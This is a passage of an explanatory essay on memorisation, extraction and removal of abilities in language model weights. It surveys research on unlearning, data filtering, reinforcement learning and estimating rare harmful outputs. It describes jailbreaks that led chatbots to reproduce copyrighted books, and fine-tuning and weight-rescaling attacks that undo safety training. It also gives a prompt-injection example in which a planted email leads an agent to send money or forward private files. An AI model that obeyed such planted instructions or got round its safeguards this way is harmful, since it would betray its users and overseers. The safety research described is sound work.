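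With enough attempts, a model might produce a text by luck without having memorised it. To check this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on emails from outside the training data. Of these emails, 0.3% had at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 attempts, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails, so luck was a small part of the result.

Exact matching also misses copies with a changed comma or a different spelling. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) includes copies with small differences, and finds that 2.57% of Wikipedia passages were extractable from the open model OLMo 2 32B, compared with 1.42% under exact matching. Some passages with no chance of appearing exactly had over an 85% chance of appearing with small differences.

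### Whole books

A model can have memorised an entire book even if its average rate of memorisation across books is low. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open models on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, computing at each point the probability that a model given 50 tokens of the book would produce the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

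Two books show how much the results depend on the work. One is *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over the training of its Llama models.

| Model | Book | Share of book in passages with probability of at least 1% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
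| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models had trained on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that includes both novels. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the passages in the collection on average, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*.

As a control, Cooper and colleagues ran the test on four books published in 2025, after the Llama models' training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage had a probability near 0.1%. In one of these books, the most likely of about 62,000 passages had a probability of roughly one in 10 quadrillion.

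They then tried to get all of *Harry Potter* out of Llama 3.1 70B. Starting from the six tokens "Mr. and Mrs. D", they used beam search and fed the model's own output back to it. The only other help they gave was a chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. This produced an almost perfect copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

The prompt's six tokens, from a vocabulary of about 128,000, carry at most about 100 bits. The book has about 100,000 tokens, and encoding it would take over 200,000 bits with a model that gave each correct token a probability of 20%. Beam search makes no random choices, so almost all of the text must have come from the weights.

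Commercial chatbots have refusals and filters that open models lack. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025, giving each the opening of a book and repeatedly asking for more (*Extracting books from production language models*). Without a jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of *Harry Potter* in long, nearly exact stretches, and Grok 3 produced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed a jailbreak and then produced 95.8%. GPT-4.1 also needed one, but it refused to continue after the first chapter and produced 4.0%.

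The figure for GPT-4.1 may reflect its refusals more than its memory, so it is only a minimum for what the weights hold. *Harry Potter* is also unusual, since most of the experiments on 11 copyrighted books extracted 10% or less.

### When the prompt gives the text away

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can make models reproduce far more text. After fine-tuning on novels, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 were asked to expand plot summaries of other novels into full prose. By the paper's main measure, they reproduced up to 85–90% of a book.

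Cooper argues that the measure can't separate memory from what the prompt supplies. The summaries in the prompts were about half as long as the original excerpts and listed the events in order, often in the book's own words. The models wrote 100 versions of each excerpt, and any run of five words from anywhere in the book counted, although the usual minimum for claiming extraction is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The study removed five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but a model could still assemble a phrase from names and words scattered through the summary.

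The study did not test books published after the models were trained, which would have shown how high the measure goes without memorisation. The closest test used a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on synthetic stories, which still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*. The study describes this condition as "near-zero extraction".

Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of up to about 460 words, are genuine. No summary could lead a model to produce hundreds of consecutive matching words by chance. The study is therefore good evidence that these models had memorised parts of some books, but the 85–90% figure includes both stored and supplied text in unknown proportions.

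### How much the weights can hold

Morris and colleagues measured storage capacity by training small GPT-style models on random strings. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704 bits. As the researchers added strings, the total that a model memorised rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings.

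The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter across model sizes. Storing each parameter as a 32-bit number instead of a 16-bit one raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra bits did not add memory capacity.

The exact number is uncertain. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same approach to its own small transformers and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. Both figures measure how much the models stored after training, and better training might make them store more. Morris and colleagues tested only models with up to about 20 million parameters, so applying their figure to models hundreds of times larger is an extrapolation.

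The uncertainty hardly matters for the claim that "everything is in the weights". Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 training tokens. If each token carries 2.3 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 20%, the model has room for less than a thousandth of its training text, even if it stores nothing else. Even if every bit of every 16-bit parameter stored text, the share would be below 0.4%.

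The weights can't contain all the texts they make possible, or even all the texts the model trained on. They contain a rule that gives a probability for any text without having to store it.

A model still has plenty of room to store any single work or secret. By the same arithmetic, *Harry Potter* takes up the capacity of about 64,000 parameters, less than a millionth of Llama 3.1 70B, and a thousand tokens of dangerous instructions would take up about 650 parameters. Whether a model has memorised a particular text depends largely on its training.

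Whether a model stores a text depends most on how often the text is repeated in the training data. Hayes and colleagues found that Pythia was more likely to output a phone number the more often it occurred there. When Morris and colleagues removed all duplicates and trained on enough text, their models reproduced training passages hardly more often than passages outside the training data. They conclude that in this situation all successful extraction is due to generalisation. This situation does not apply to popular books, because many websites repeat passages from them.

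Text can also leave a trace in the weights that prompts fail to bring out. In some of their tests, Morris and colleagues could tell quite reliably whether a model had trained on a passage by measuring how well it predicted the passage, but they couldn't extract any of the passages.

### What courts have decided

In copyright cases, a copy in the output and a copy in the weights raise separate questions. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. In November 2025, a court in Munich found that both the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers and the memorised lyrics in the model can be infringing copies. According to Ahmed and colleagues, simple prompts were enough to make ChatGPT produce the lyrics, and the ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

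Also in November 2025, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because its weights do not store them. The two rulings reach opposite conclusions but don't directly contradict each other, because they apply different laws to different kinds of model. Both depend on whether the model stores the work, and the measurements on books suggest that this can vary between works within the same model.

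US courts found in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, with limits. Ahmed and colleagues note that neither case's plaintiffs presented convincing evidence that the models could output copies of their books. Cooper and colleagues extracted less than 0.4% of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* from any model they tested, so such evidence would have been hard to find for that book.

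Cooper and colleagues think that Llama 3.1 70B may legally be a derivative work of *Harry Potter* but not of most other books. They conclude that class actions, which require the members of a group to have the same complaint, are poorly suited to claims about memorisation. They also suggest that a developer bears more responsibility if a simple prompt produces a copy than if a user needs thousands of attempts. If a court found that a model is an unlawful copy, it could award up to $150,000 per work and might order the model destroyed.

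### Harmful knowledge and harmful actions

For security, the source of an output matters because it determines what an attacker has to know in advance. Someone who wants a stranger's medical history or instructions for making a pathogen does not have the text, so they can't put it into the prompt. Whether the model is dangerous to that extent depends on what its weights contain, or what it can work out from them. A proof that some prompt produces the instructions makes no difference if only a person who already has the instructions could write that prompt. (Getting a chatbot to repeat a harmful text one already has yields little more than an embarrassing screenshot.)

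AI agents are models that operate software by writing commands. An attacker who wants an agent to take an action usually knows the full output in advance. For example, an attacker who plants instructions in an email may want the recipient's agent to send £5,000 to a certain account. The command is perhaps 30 tokens long, and the attacker can dictate all of them. The attacker needs the agent because it has access to the victim's bank account, which the attacker lacks.

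Erasing knowledge from the weights does not help here. An agent that pays bills must be able to write payment commands, and a fraudulent command differs from an honest one only in the account number, which the attacker supplies. The attack is therefore dangerous if the fraudulent command is reachable. The same applies to robots. Jiang and Haghtalab give the example of a video clip that, when played to a robot, could cause it to perform a chosen sequence of actions.

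The two kinds of harm can also occur together. An attacker may instruct an agent to forward its user's private files. The attacker knows the command but not the contents of the files. The agent gets those from the other material it is reading, not from the attacker or the model's weights, so even a model that has memorised nothing can leak secrets this way.

### How partial knowledge unlocks the rest

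One reply to this distinction is that attackers usually know part of the text they want, and that including a little of it in the prompt can draw much more from the weights. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B when they prompted it with 50 tokens of the book, and nearly 80% when they used 800 tokens. A test with only short prompts would have missed most of what the model had stored.

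Jailbreaks that force the model to begin with a phrase of agreement work the same way. An expert can supply more, by asking about the right step of a process or spotting the one correct answer among many wrong ones. The expert contributes some of the bits and needs fewer from the model, so a chemist may get useful help from a model that would be harmless in a novice's hands.

This also complicates the case for filtering dangerous texts out of the training data. A user might paste a technical paper into the prompt and have the model explain and apply it, using facts from the paper and skills stored in the weights.

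The difference between supplied and stored content is therefore one of degree, and researchers can measure it by how much of a text someone has to provide before the model completes it. Jiang and Haghtalab also propose counting the queries an attacker needs to get close to a harmful output when each query can build on earlier answers.

But as Cooper and colleagues lengthened the prompts, the share of *Beloved* and two other books that could be extracted began to level off before it reached the whole text. For a 2025 novel that the model had never seen, the share stayed at zero apart from the copyright notice, even when the prompt contained 800 tokens of the novel. An attacker who needs the exact wording of text the model has never seen, such as a password or a private letter, gains very little from knowing the page before it. Dangerous instructions are less protected, because they don't have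 to match any document word for word, and a capable model may be able to work out the missing steps from what it learned elsewhere.

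## Whether training can remove an output or only make it rarer

Everything in a model's output comes from the prompt, the weights or chance, so a developer who worries about dangerous instructions can try to get them out of the weights. Suppression makes an output rarer but leaves the ability behind it in place, so some prompt may bring the output back. Removal takes the ability out of the weights, and then no prompt can bring the output back unless it supplies the missing content itself. (This is why Wolf and colleagues exempt behaviour that training has removed completely from their theorem.)

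Even after removal, the model could still produce the right instructions by luck, but no more often than a model that never learned them.

### Refusal training

To train refusals, a developer rewards the model for declining a set of harmful requests. This makes the model more likely to refuse similar requests. The reward depends only on the reply, so the weights can keep all the knowledge needed to answer.

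*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reports the view that safety training often works as a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them. Jailbreaks fit this view, because they get a model to use knowledge without teaching it again. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, fits it too. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo existing protections for open models with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. Sometimes harmless text on other subjects is enough. Such text can't teach a model anything dangerous, so the dangerous knowledge must already have been in the weights.

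### Unlearning after training

Unlearning methods try to erase knowledge from a trained model. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs training backwards on the unwanted texts so that the model predicts them worse. It is usually combined with ordinary training on other texts to protect the model's other abilities. Another common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal vectors in a random direction when the model reads unwanted text and holds them steady for other text.

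A model that fails questions after unlearning may have lost the answers or may only have stopped giving them. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) distinguishes the two by defining removal as leaving zero mutual information between the final weights and the answer. For example, if unlearning has removed the World Health Organization's founding year, 1948, the final weights would have been the same, apart from chance, if the year had been 1949.

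Nobody can check this directly, so they devised a test:

1. Collect facts that reveal nothing about each other, such as the years of unrelated events, and split them into five groups of 157.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all five groups.
3. Fine-tune the model on four of the groups, which hold 628 facts.
4. Test it on the fifth.

The retraining can't teach the model the answers in the fifth group. If they come back, the weights still held them.

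Deeb and Roger ran this test mainly on Llama 3 8B, using a form of gradient ascent, training on false answers, and RMU. They tuned each method so that the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on other subjects. For facts from pretraining, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Stronger unlearning did not help much. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other subjects to 25%, retraining brought accuracy on the unlearned years back to a high level.

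The results were different for random birthdays that the researchers had invented and taught to the model by fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, less than 35% of the accuracy on these came back. Studies that teach a model artificial facts and then test unlearning on them may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is.

Prompts can also undo unlearning. *RepSelect* (2026) reports that after unlearning with existing methods, a handful of examples in the prompt brings the behaviour back. It proposes editing only the internal features that other subjects don't share, because fine-tuning attacks tend to recover the shared ones. Measured after an attempt at relearning, this method reduced the probability of unwanted answers by 4 to 40 times as much as five common methods did, and examples in the prompt had almost no effect. However, the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*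 (2026) still classes most gradient-based methods as suppression and calls true forgetting an open challenge.

### Copying the outputs into a fresh network

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested a case of unlearning that was almost perfect when judged by outputs alone. They trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another, the "oracle", on the English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on text in both languages, until almost no difference was left. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned the language much faster than the oracle.

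They also trained a network with random starting weights to match the oracle, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. This copy and the one made from the bilingual model gave nearly the same outputs, so the difference in how fast they learned Korean must come from what the bilingual model's weights had kept.

This suggests a way to turn suppression into removal. A developer suppresses the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a fresh network to copy that model's outputs (distillation). The outputs contain little of the suppressed ability, so little of it reaches the copy. In tests of unlearning Korean and of unlearning multiplication and division, the copies resisted relearning far better than the models they were trained to copy, in some cases almost as well as a model that had never been trained on the material.

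Distillation takes nearly as much computation as training a new model. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging the unlearned model's weights with random noise and repairing them by distillation. With more noise, the repair takes longer and less of the old ability survives. At the strongest setting, the repaired model was as robust as one trained on perfectly filtered data, and took 60–80% as much computation. The method also improved the resistance of Gemma-2-2B, a model released by Google, on dangerous biology and hacking, but lowered its score on a general knowledge test by an average of 4.88%. Other methods had a similar trade-off on that model. Lee and colleagues attribute the result to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

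### Why researchers test removal by fine-tuning

Nobody can try every prompt, so the fact that some jailbreaks fail is weak evidence that all would. Fine-tuning is a broader test because it changes the weights directly and doesn't depend on anyone's skill at writing prompts. If a little fine-tuning restores far more of an ability than the new examples could have taught, the model still had that ability. Fine-tuning is also the most important attack on a model whose weights anyone can download.

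We can learn less about prompts from these results. The bilingual model relearned Korean quickly even though its outputs had almost matched the oracle's. Lee and colleagues checked the match only on their own texts, but if it held for every possible prompt, no prompt could get more Korean out of this model than out of one that never learned any. An ability can therefore remain in the weights where fine-tuning recovers it but prompts do not. Similarly, steering puts a model into internal states that no text prompt can match exactly.

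Slow recovery of facts during retraining doesn't prove that they were removed either. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, in which case retraining on some facts might not uncover the others.

### Leaving the material out of the training data

A model can't store a fact it never saw and can't infer. O'Brien and colleagues tested how far this protects a model by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They targeted knowledge related to biological weapons and measured it with questions about harmless but related facts, such as which mutations appeared when a flu virus spread through the air between mammals.

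To build the filter, they had a language model list key terms from 24,453 papers on the subject. The strict version dropped every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version, which they used only in the last stage of training, passed those documents to a small classifier and kept the ones it judged harmless.

Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a version without visible options, where the model has to assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. On that version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance, and they showed no loss on unrelated subjects. In this format, they also resisted two prompt attacks well, one that put 16 sample questions and answers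 in the prompt and one that used an automated search for adversarial text.

In the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers on the subject. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly broke those protections but gave the filtered models no knowledge of the subject.

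However, the filtered models could still use the missing facts when the prompt contained them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from paper abstracts and put the relevant abstract before each one. The filtered models answered well, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read a biology paper. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal vectors when it processes dangerous material, did stop models from using the abstract. But every combination of defences failed when attackers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

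O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper could also read it without a model. This is somewhat reassuring when the paper alone is enough, but less so when the reader needs a model to explain and apply it.

### A dispute over the fine-tuning results

A later analysis of the same models challenges their resistance to fine-tuning. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, and its output depends only on their product. Weights of 1 and 1 then give the same output as weights of 8 and 1/8. In a training step, each weight changes in proportion to the other, so the product changes in proportion to a² + b². This sum is 2 for the first pair and about 64 for the second, so the model with the second pair learns about 32 times as fast at first.

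Attention layers contain such products. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, multiplied one set of attention weights by a constant and divided the matching set by the same constant. This takes one pass over those weights and no training. They then fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models on biology questions for 293 steps:

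| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that, after allowing for scale, filtering may give little or no resistance to fine-tuning. The last row supports part of this, since a model that had learned all the filtered facts did slightly worse on new questions than the ordinary filtered model. But the rescaled filtered model still trailed the unfiltered one by 6 points on new questions, where knowledge from pretraining should help most. With three runs per model and standard deviations of up to 5 points, that gap could be real or noise. The attack was also much shorter than the original study's 10,000 steps.

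Each model gives the same answers before and after the rescaling, so the speed of relearning can change a great deal while the set of outputs that prompts can produce stays the same. The better evidence that prompts can't extract the filtered facts is that the facts were never in the data and that the prompt attacks failed.

### What filters miss

That evidence depends on how well the filter works. GPT-2 was trained on English documents, but some contained a sentence or two of French, and its developers found that prompts could get the model to produce basic French. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, take this as a reason to filter single tokens instead of whole documents. Token filtering can remove a medical aside from a news story and keep the rest of the story.

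"Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering" tested the removal of medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After individual tokens were filtered from its training data, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents was less effective, equivalent to training with only about 1/30 of the computation. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are far larger.

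After the same refusal training, models whose training data had medical tokens filtered out refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford suspect that a model can recognise these questions without knowing medicine because it only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. A developer can therefore use filtering and refusal training together.

Labels are a weak point, because a developer has to sort billions of documents at low cost. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reserves some neurons and attention heads for the unwanted subject. Training on documents labelled as being on that subject is allowed to change only these parts, which the developer sets to zero after training. Unlabelled documents on the subject also tend to change mainly the reserved parts, so the method tolerates missed labels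 better than filtering does. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) uses a similar idea to produce models with different sets of abilities from one training run.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, put the filtered documents to use. They train on the filtered data but take one step of gradient ascent on the medical documents after every 50 ordinary steps, so that the model gets worse at medicine while it learns everything else. Both studies counted how many tokens of fine-tuning brought a model back to the unfiltered model's performance on the subject:

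| Study | Filtering documents | RMU | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues: biology, 254 million parameters | 85–92 million | 13 million | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi: medicine, 1 billion parameters | 0.10 million | 0.15 million (on top of filtering) | 2.09 million |

Undoing the new method of Glarou and Jaggi took about twenty times as many tokens as undoing filtering alone. But the larger number, 2.09 million, is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and the smaller, 100,000, would fit in one novel. The two studies differ by a factor of more than 800 on how many tokens it takes to undo filtering, so their figures depend heavily on the subject, the filter and the attack. The figures are useful for comparing methods within a study, but a developer can't use them to predict how long a product would hold out.

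### Why general skill can rebuild what was left out

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI applied filtering to a leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed material on cyberattacks but kept the model's general coding skills. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without filtering, but it still did better than its predecessor.

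Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept most of its hacking skill. One possible reason is that the filter was incomplete. According to The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the filter removed material from the middle stage of training and from the reinforcement-learning tasks, so earlier training data may still have included text about hacking.

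A perfect filter would probably have left much of the skill too. Finding a flaw in a program requires reading code closely, working out what happens with unexpected input and testing the guess, and models learn all of this from fixing ordinary bugs. The biology questions are different, because nobody can work out from general principles which mutations appeared in a particular experiment. Rosati and colleagues similarly note that their own measure can be zero for a set of harmful documents that the model never saw, even though safe documents taught it most of what it needs for the harmful task.

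Filtering therefore works best for arbitrary details and worst for skills that follow from other skills. It is also harder to test whether a skill is gone than whether a detail is. Deeb and Roger's method needs facts that reveal nothing about each other, and they say they could hardly apply it to an ability such as coding. To remove the rest of Kimi's hacking skill, Moonshot might have had to remove some of the programming ability people want the model for.

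### Whether reinforcement learning adds outputs

The opposite question is whether later training can give a model abilities that its earlier training did not. Developers now teach reasoning largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers or runs the code, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Because the model learns only from its own attempts, training can't reward a solution the model never finds. It is therefore plausible that the method only makes more likely what the model could already do.

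Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. They compared models with up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model find its existing solutions faster but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation from a stronger model did add new solutions.

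The weakness of such arguments is that even a tiny chance *p* per attempt adds up. Pass@k for a single problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sets out, and it approaches 100% as *k* grows:

| Chance per attempt | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts | 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 72% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12% | 64% | over 99.9% |
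| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 63% |

Under plain sampling, softmax gives every solution a positive probability, so any model could solve every problem if it had unlimited attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even a program that picks tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. For a 1,000-token solution and a vocabulary of 50,000, it would need about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ attempts. The claim that a base model already had an ability is therefore meaningful only when it comes with a number of attempts, and it means less as that number rises.

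Lucky guesses can also inflate scores when a model gets many attempts. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition that Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems in 1,024 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that large values of *k*, the number of attempts, therefore reward luck. It proposes counting only problems on which at least a set share of attempts succeed. With a 10% threshold, random guessing would solve almost none. This measure also changes the ranking of popular training methods.

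Yue and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it solved in a school mathematics set, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. The result also held for programming, where guesswork is very unlikely to pass all the tests. They used top-p sampling at 0.95, which excludes unlikely tokens, so the successes don't arise just because softmax gives every token some probability. They therefore have good evidence, at a few hundred attempts, that the base models had real ability.

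It is less clear whether reinforcement learning generally narrows that ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that training on a planned sequence of problems can extend a model's reasoning ability beyond that of its base model. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) used 1,060 new competition problems and stricter statistics to retest whether base models overtake their trained versions when given enough attempts. It confirmed the effect in two models with 1.5 billion parameters, where the base model moved ahead between 11 and 63 attempts, but found no such effect in two models with 7 billion.

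The same work includes controlled training experiments in which models had up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 new problems. A model trained with a common form of reinforcement learning began to lose ground to its base model at about 200 attempts, while a model fine-tuned on example solutions stayed ahead of its base throughout. Reinforcement learning also had different effects on problems that were equally hard for the base model. On some, the success rate rose severalfold, but on a minority the model settled on a wrong answer and stopped finding the right one. The paper therefore rejects the choice between "expands" and "only sharpens" in favor of the question of what determines the effect on a particular problem.

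For an attacker, a large rise in the success rate can matter as much as a new ability. Suppose training raises the chance of a correct answer from one in a million to one in two. This mainly saves time for an attacker who can automatically test a million attack programs. It helps an attacker who can't tell a correct recipe from a wrong one much more, because that attacker couldn't have picked out the correct one from a million samples.

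## Whether the set of outputs can be searched, estimated or bounded

Filtering and unlearning leave a developer unsure how much of an unwanted ability remains in a model. Before releasing the model, the developer would like to know how often it will misbehave and, ideally, have proof that it can't produce certain outputs.

Nobody can test every prompt. There are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of 10 tokens, and even at a billion billion prompts per second, a computer would need about 3 × 10²¹ years to test them all. Testers therefore have to sample prompts and infer from the results what would happen with the ones they haven't tried.

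### What a clean test shows

If a model gives a bad reply with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent replies include no bad ones drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after a million replies without a bad one, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in a million. A service that sends a billion replies a day could still send about 3,000 bad ones a day. To lower that limit to one a day, the tester would need about three billion replies without a bad one, which is three days of the service's traffic.

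Many safety tests take only one reply per prompt, often with greedy decoding. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful reply.

| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
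| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged which replies were harmful, and its mistakes matter more in large samples. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to have drawn a harmful reply even if none had. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge is more accurate than this, since it can't have wrongly flagged more than about one in 50,000 of that model's replies. It may be less accurate on other models' replies.

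### Estimating rare replies with fewer samples

Ten thousand replies per request is too many for routine testing. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. The tester draws replies from a second model that produces unwanted replies more often, then corrects for the difference between the two models. They make the second model by steering the tested model away from refusals.

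Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the real model and 1 in 10 in the steered one. The tester draws 500 replies from the steered model and gets about 50 harmful ones. Each counts as 1/1,000 of a reply, because the real model is 1,000 times less likely to produce it. The total is 0.05 out of 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the real model's probability. Drawing 500 replies from the real model would usually have produced no harmful ones.

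The tester uses the steered model only to generate texts, then calculates how likely the real model is to write them. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it works badly if the two models differ too much, because a few replies then count so heavily that they dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the steered model with the real one, or switch to the real one after the first few tokens. They report matching the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

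*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't need the second model. It generates many replies in parallel and pauses at intervals to devote more of the sampling to suspicious ones. Suppose there are 100 unfinished replies, each with a weight of 1%, and two look suspicious. The method continues with 50 copies from the suspicious group and 50 from the rest. The suspicious copies share their group's 2%, so each has a weight of 0.04%. If five of them end up harmful and none of the others do, the estimated probability of a harmful reply is 0.2%.

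The estimate is right on average no matter how the method groups the replies, but bad grouping makes it vary widely between runs. A harm score is uninformative when a reply is only a few words long, so Liu and colleagues first group replies by the model's internal vectors and switch to the score later. They tested this on a small story-writing model with a prompt that leads to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. Their best versions were about twice as efficient as plain sampling, while random grouping was over five times less efficient.

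The averages over 40 runs were within 5% of the reference value for these versions, but that value could easily be wrong by a quarter, because only about 13 of the roughly one million stories behind it were toxic. Single runs also varied by more than the probability they were meant to estimate.

With Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 replies per run, the newer method had errors of 14% to 26% on three kinds of harmful request, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. Their method also adapts poorly if the developer later widens the definition of harm, because it concentrates on replies that met the old definition. In one case it found less than half of the newly defined harm, while most versions of the newer method had errors of about 2% or less.

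Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a technique from physics to estimate how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. They start with one story, cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending. They accept or reject the new version by a rule that favours unusual stories to a known degree, repeat this many times and correct for the bias at the end. With this method they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude below what 4.2 million ordinary samples could detect. Some of the estimates for the rarest stories might still change substantially with a longer run, but they are probably of the right order of magnitude.

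The hardest stories to read were often highly repetitive, and one repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times. The model gave some of these stories a high probability, although they were far harder to read than its training data. A tester who only imagined possible failures would probably not have thought of this one.

The analysis took about a billion tokens, which Google's models process in seconds, so a large company could afford it. But it covered one prompt at a time, and it measured readability, which changes gradually as a story changes. A method that approaches rare cases step by step has less to guide it if replies are either harmful or not. Dorman and colleagues say that testers would then need a substitute measure that varies smoothly.

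### How much a change of wording saves an attacker

An estimate for one prompt is a poor guide even to prompts with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target. Rewording alone often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading prejudice against foreigners, their estimates imply these average numbers of attempts per harmful reply:

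| Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1.1 million | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7 million | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 | 2 |

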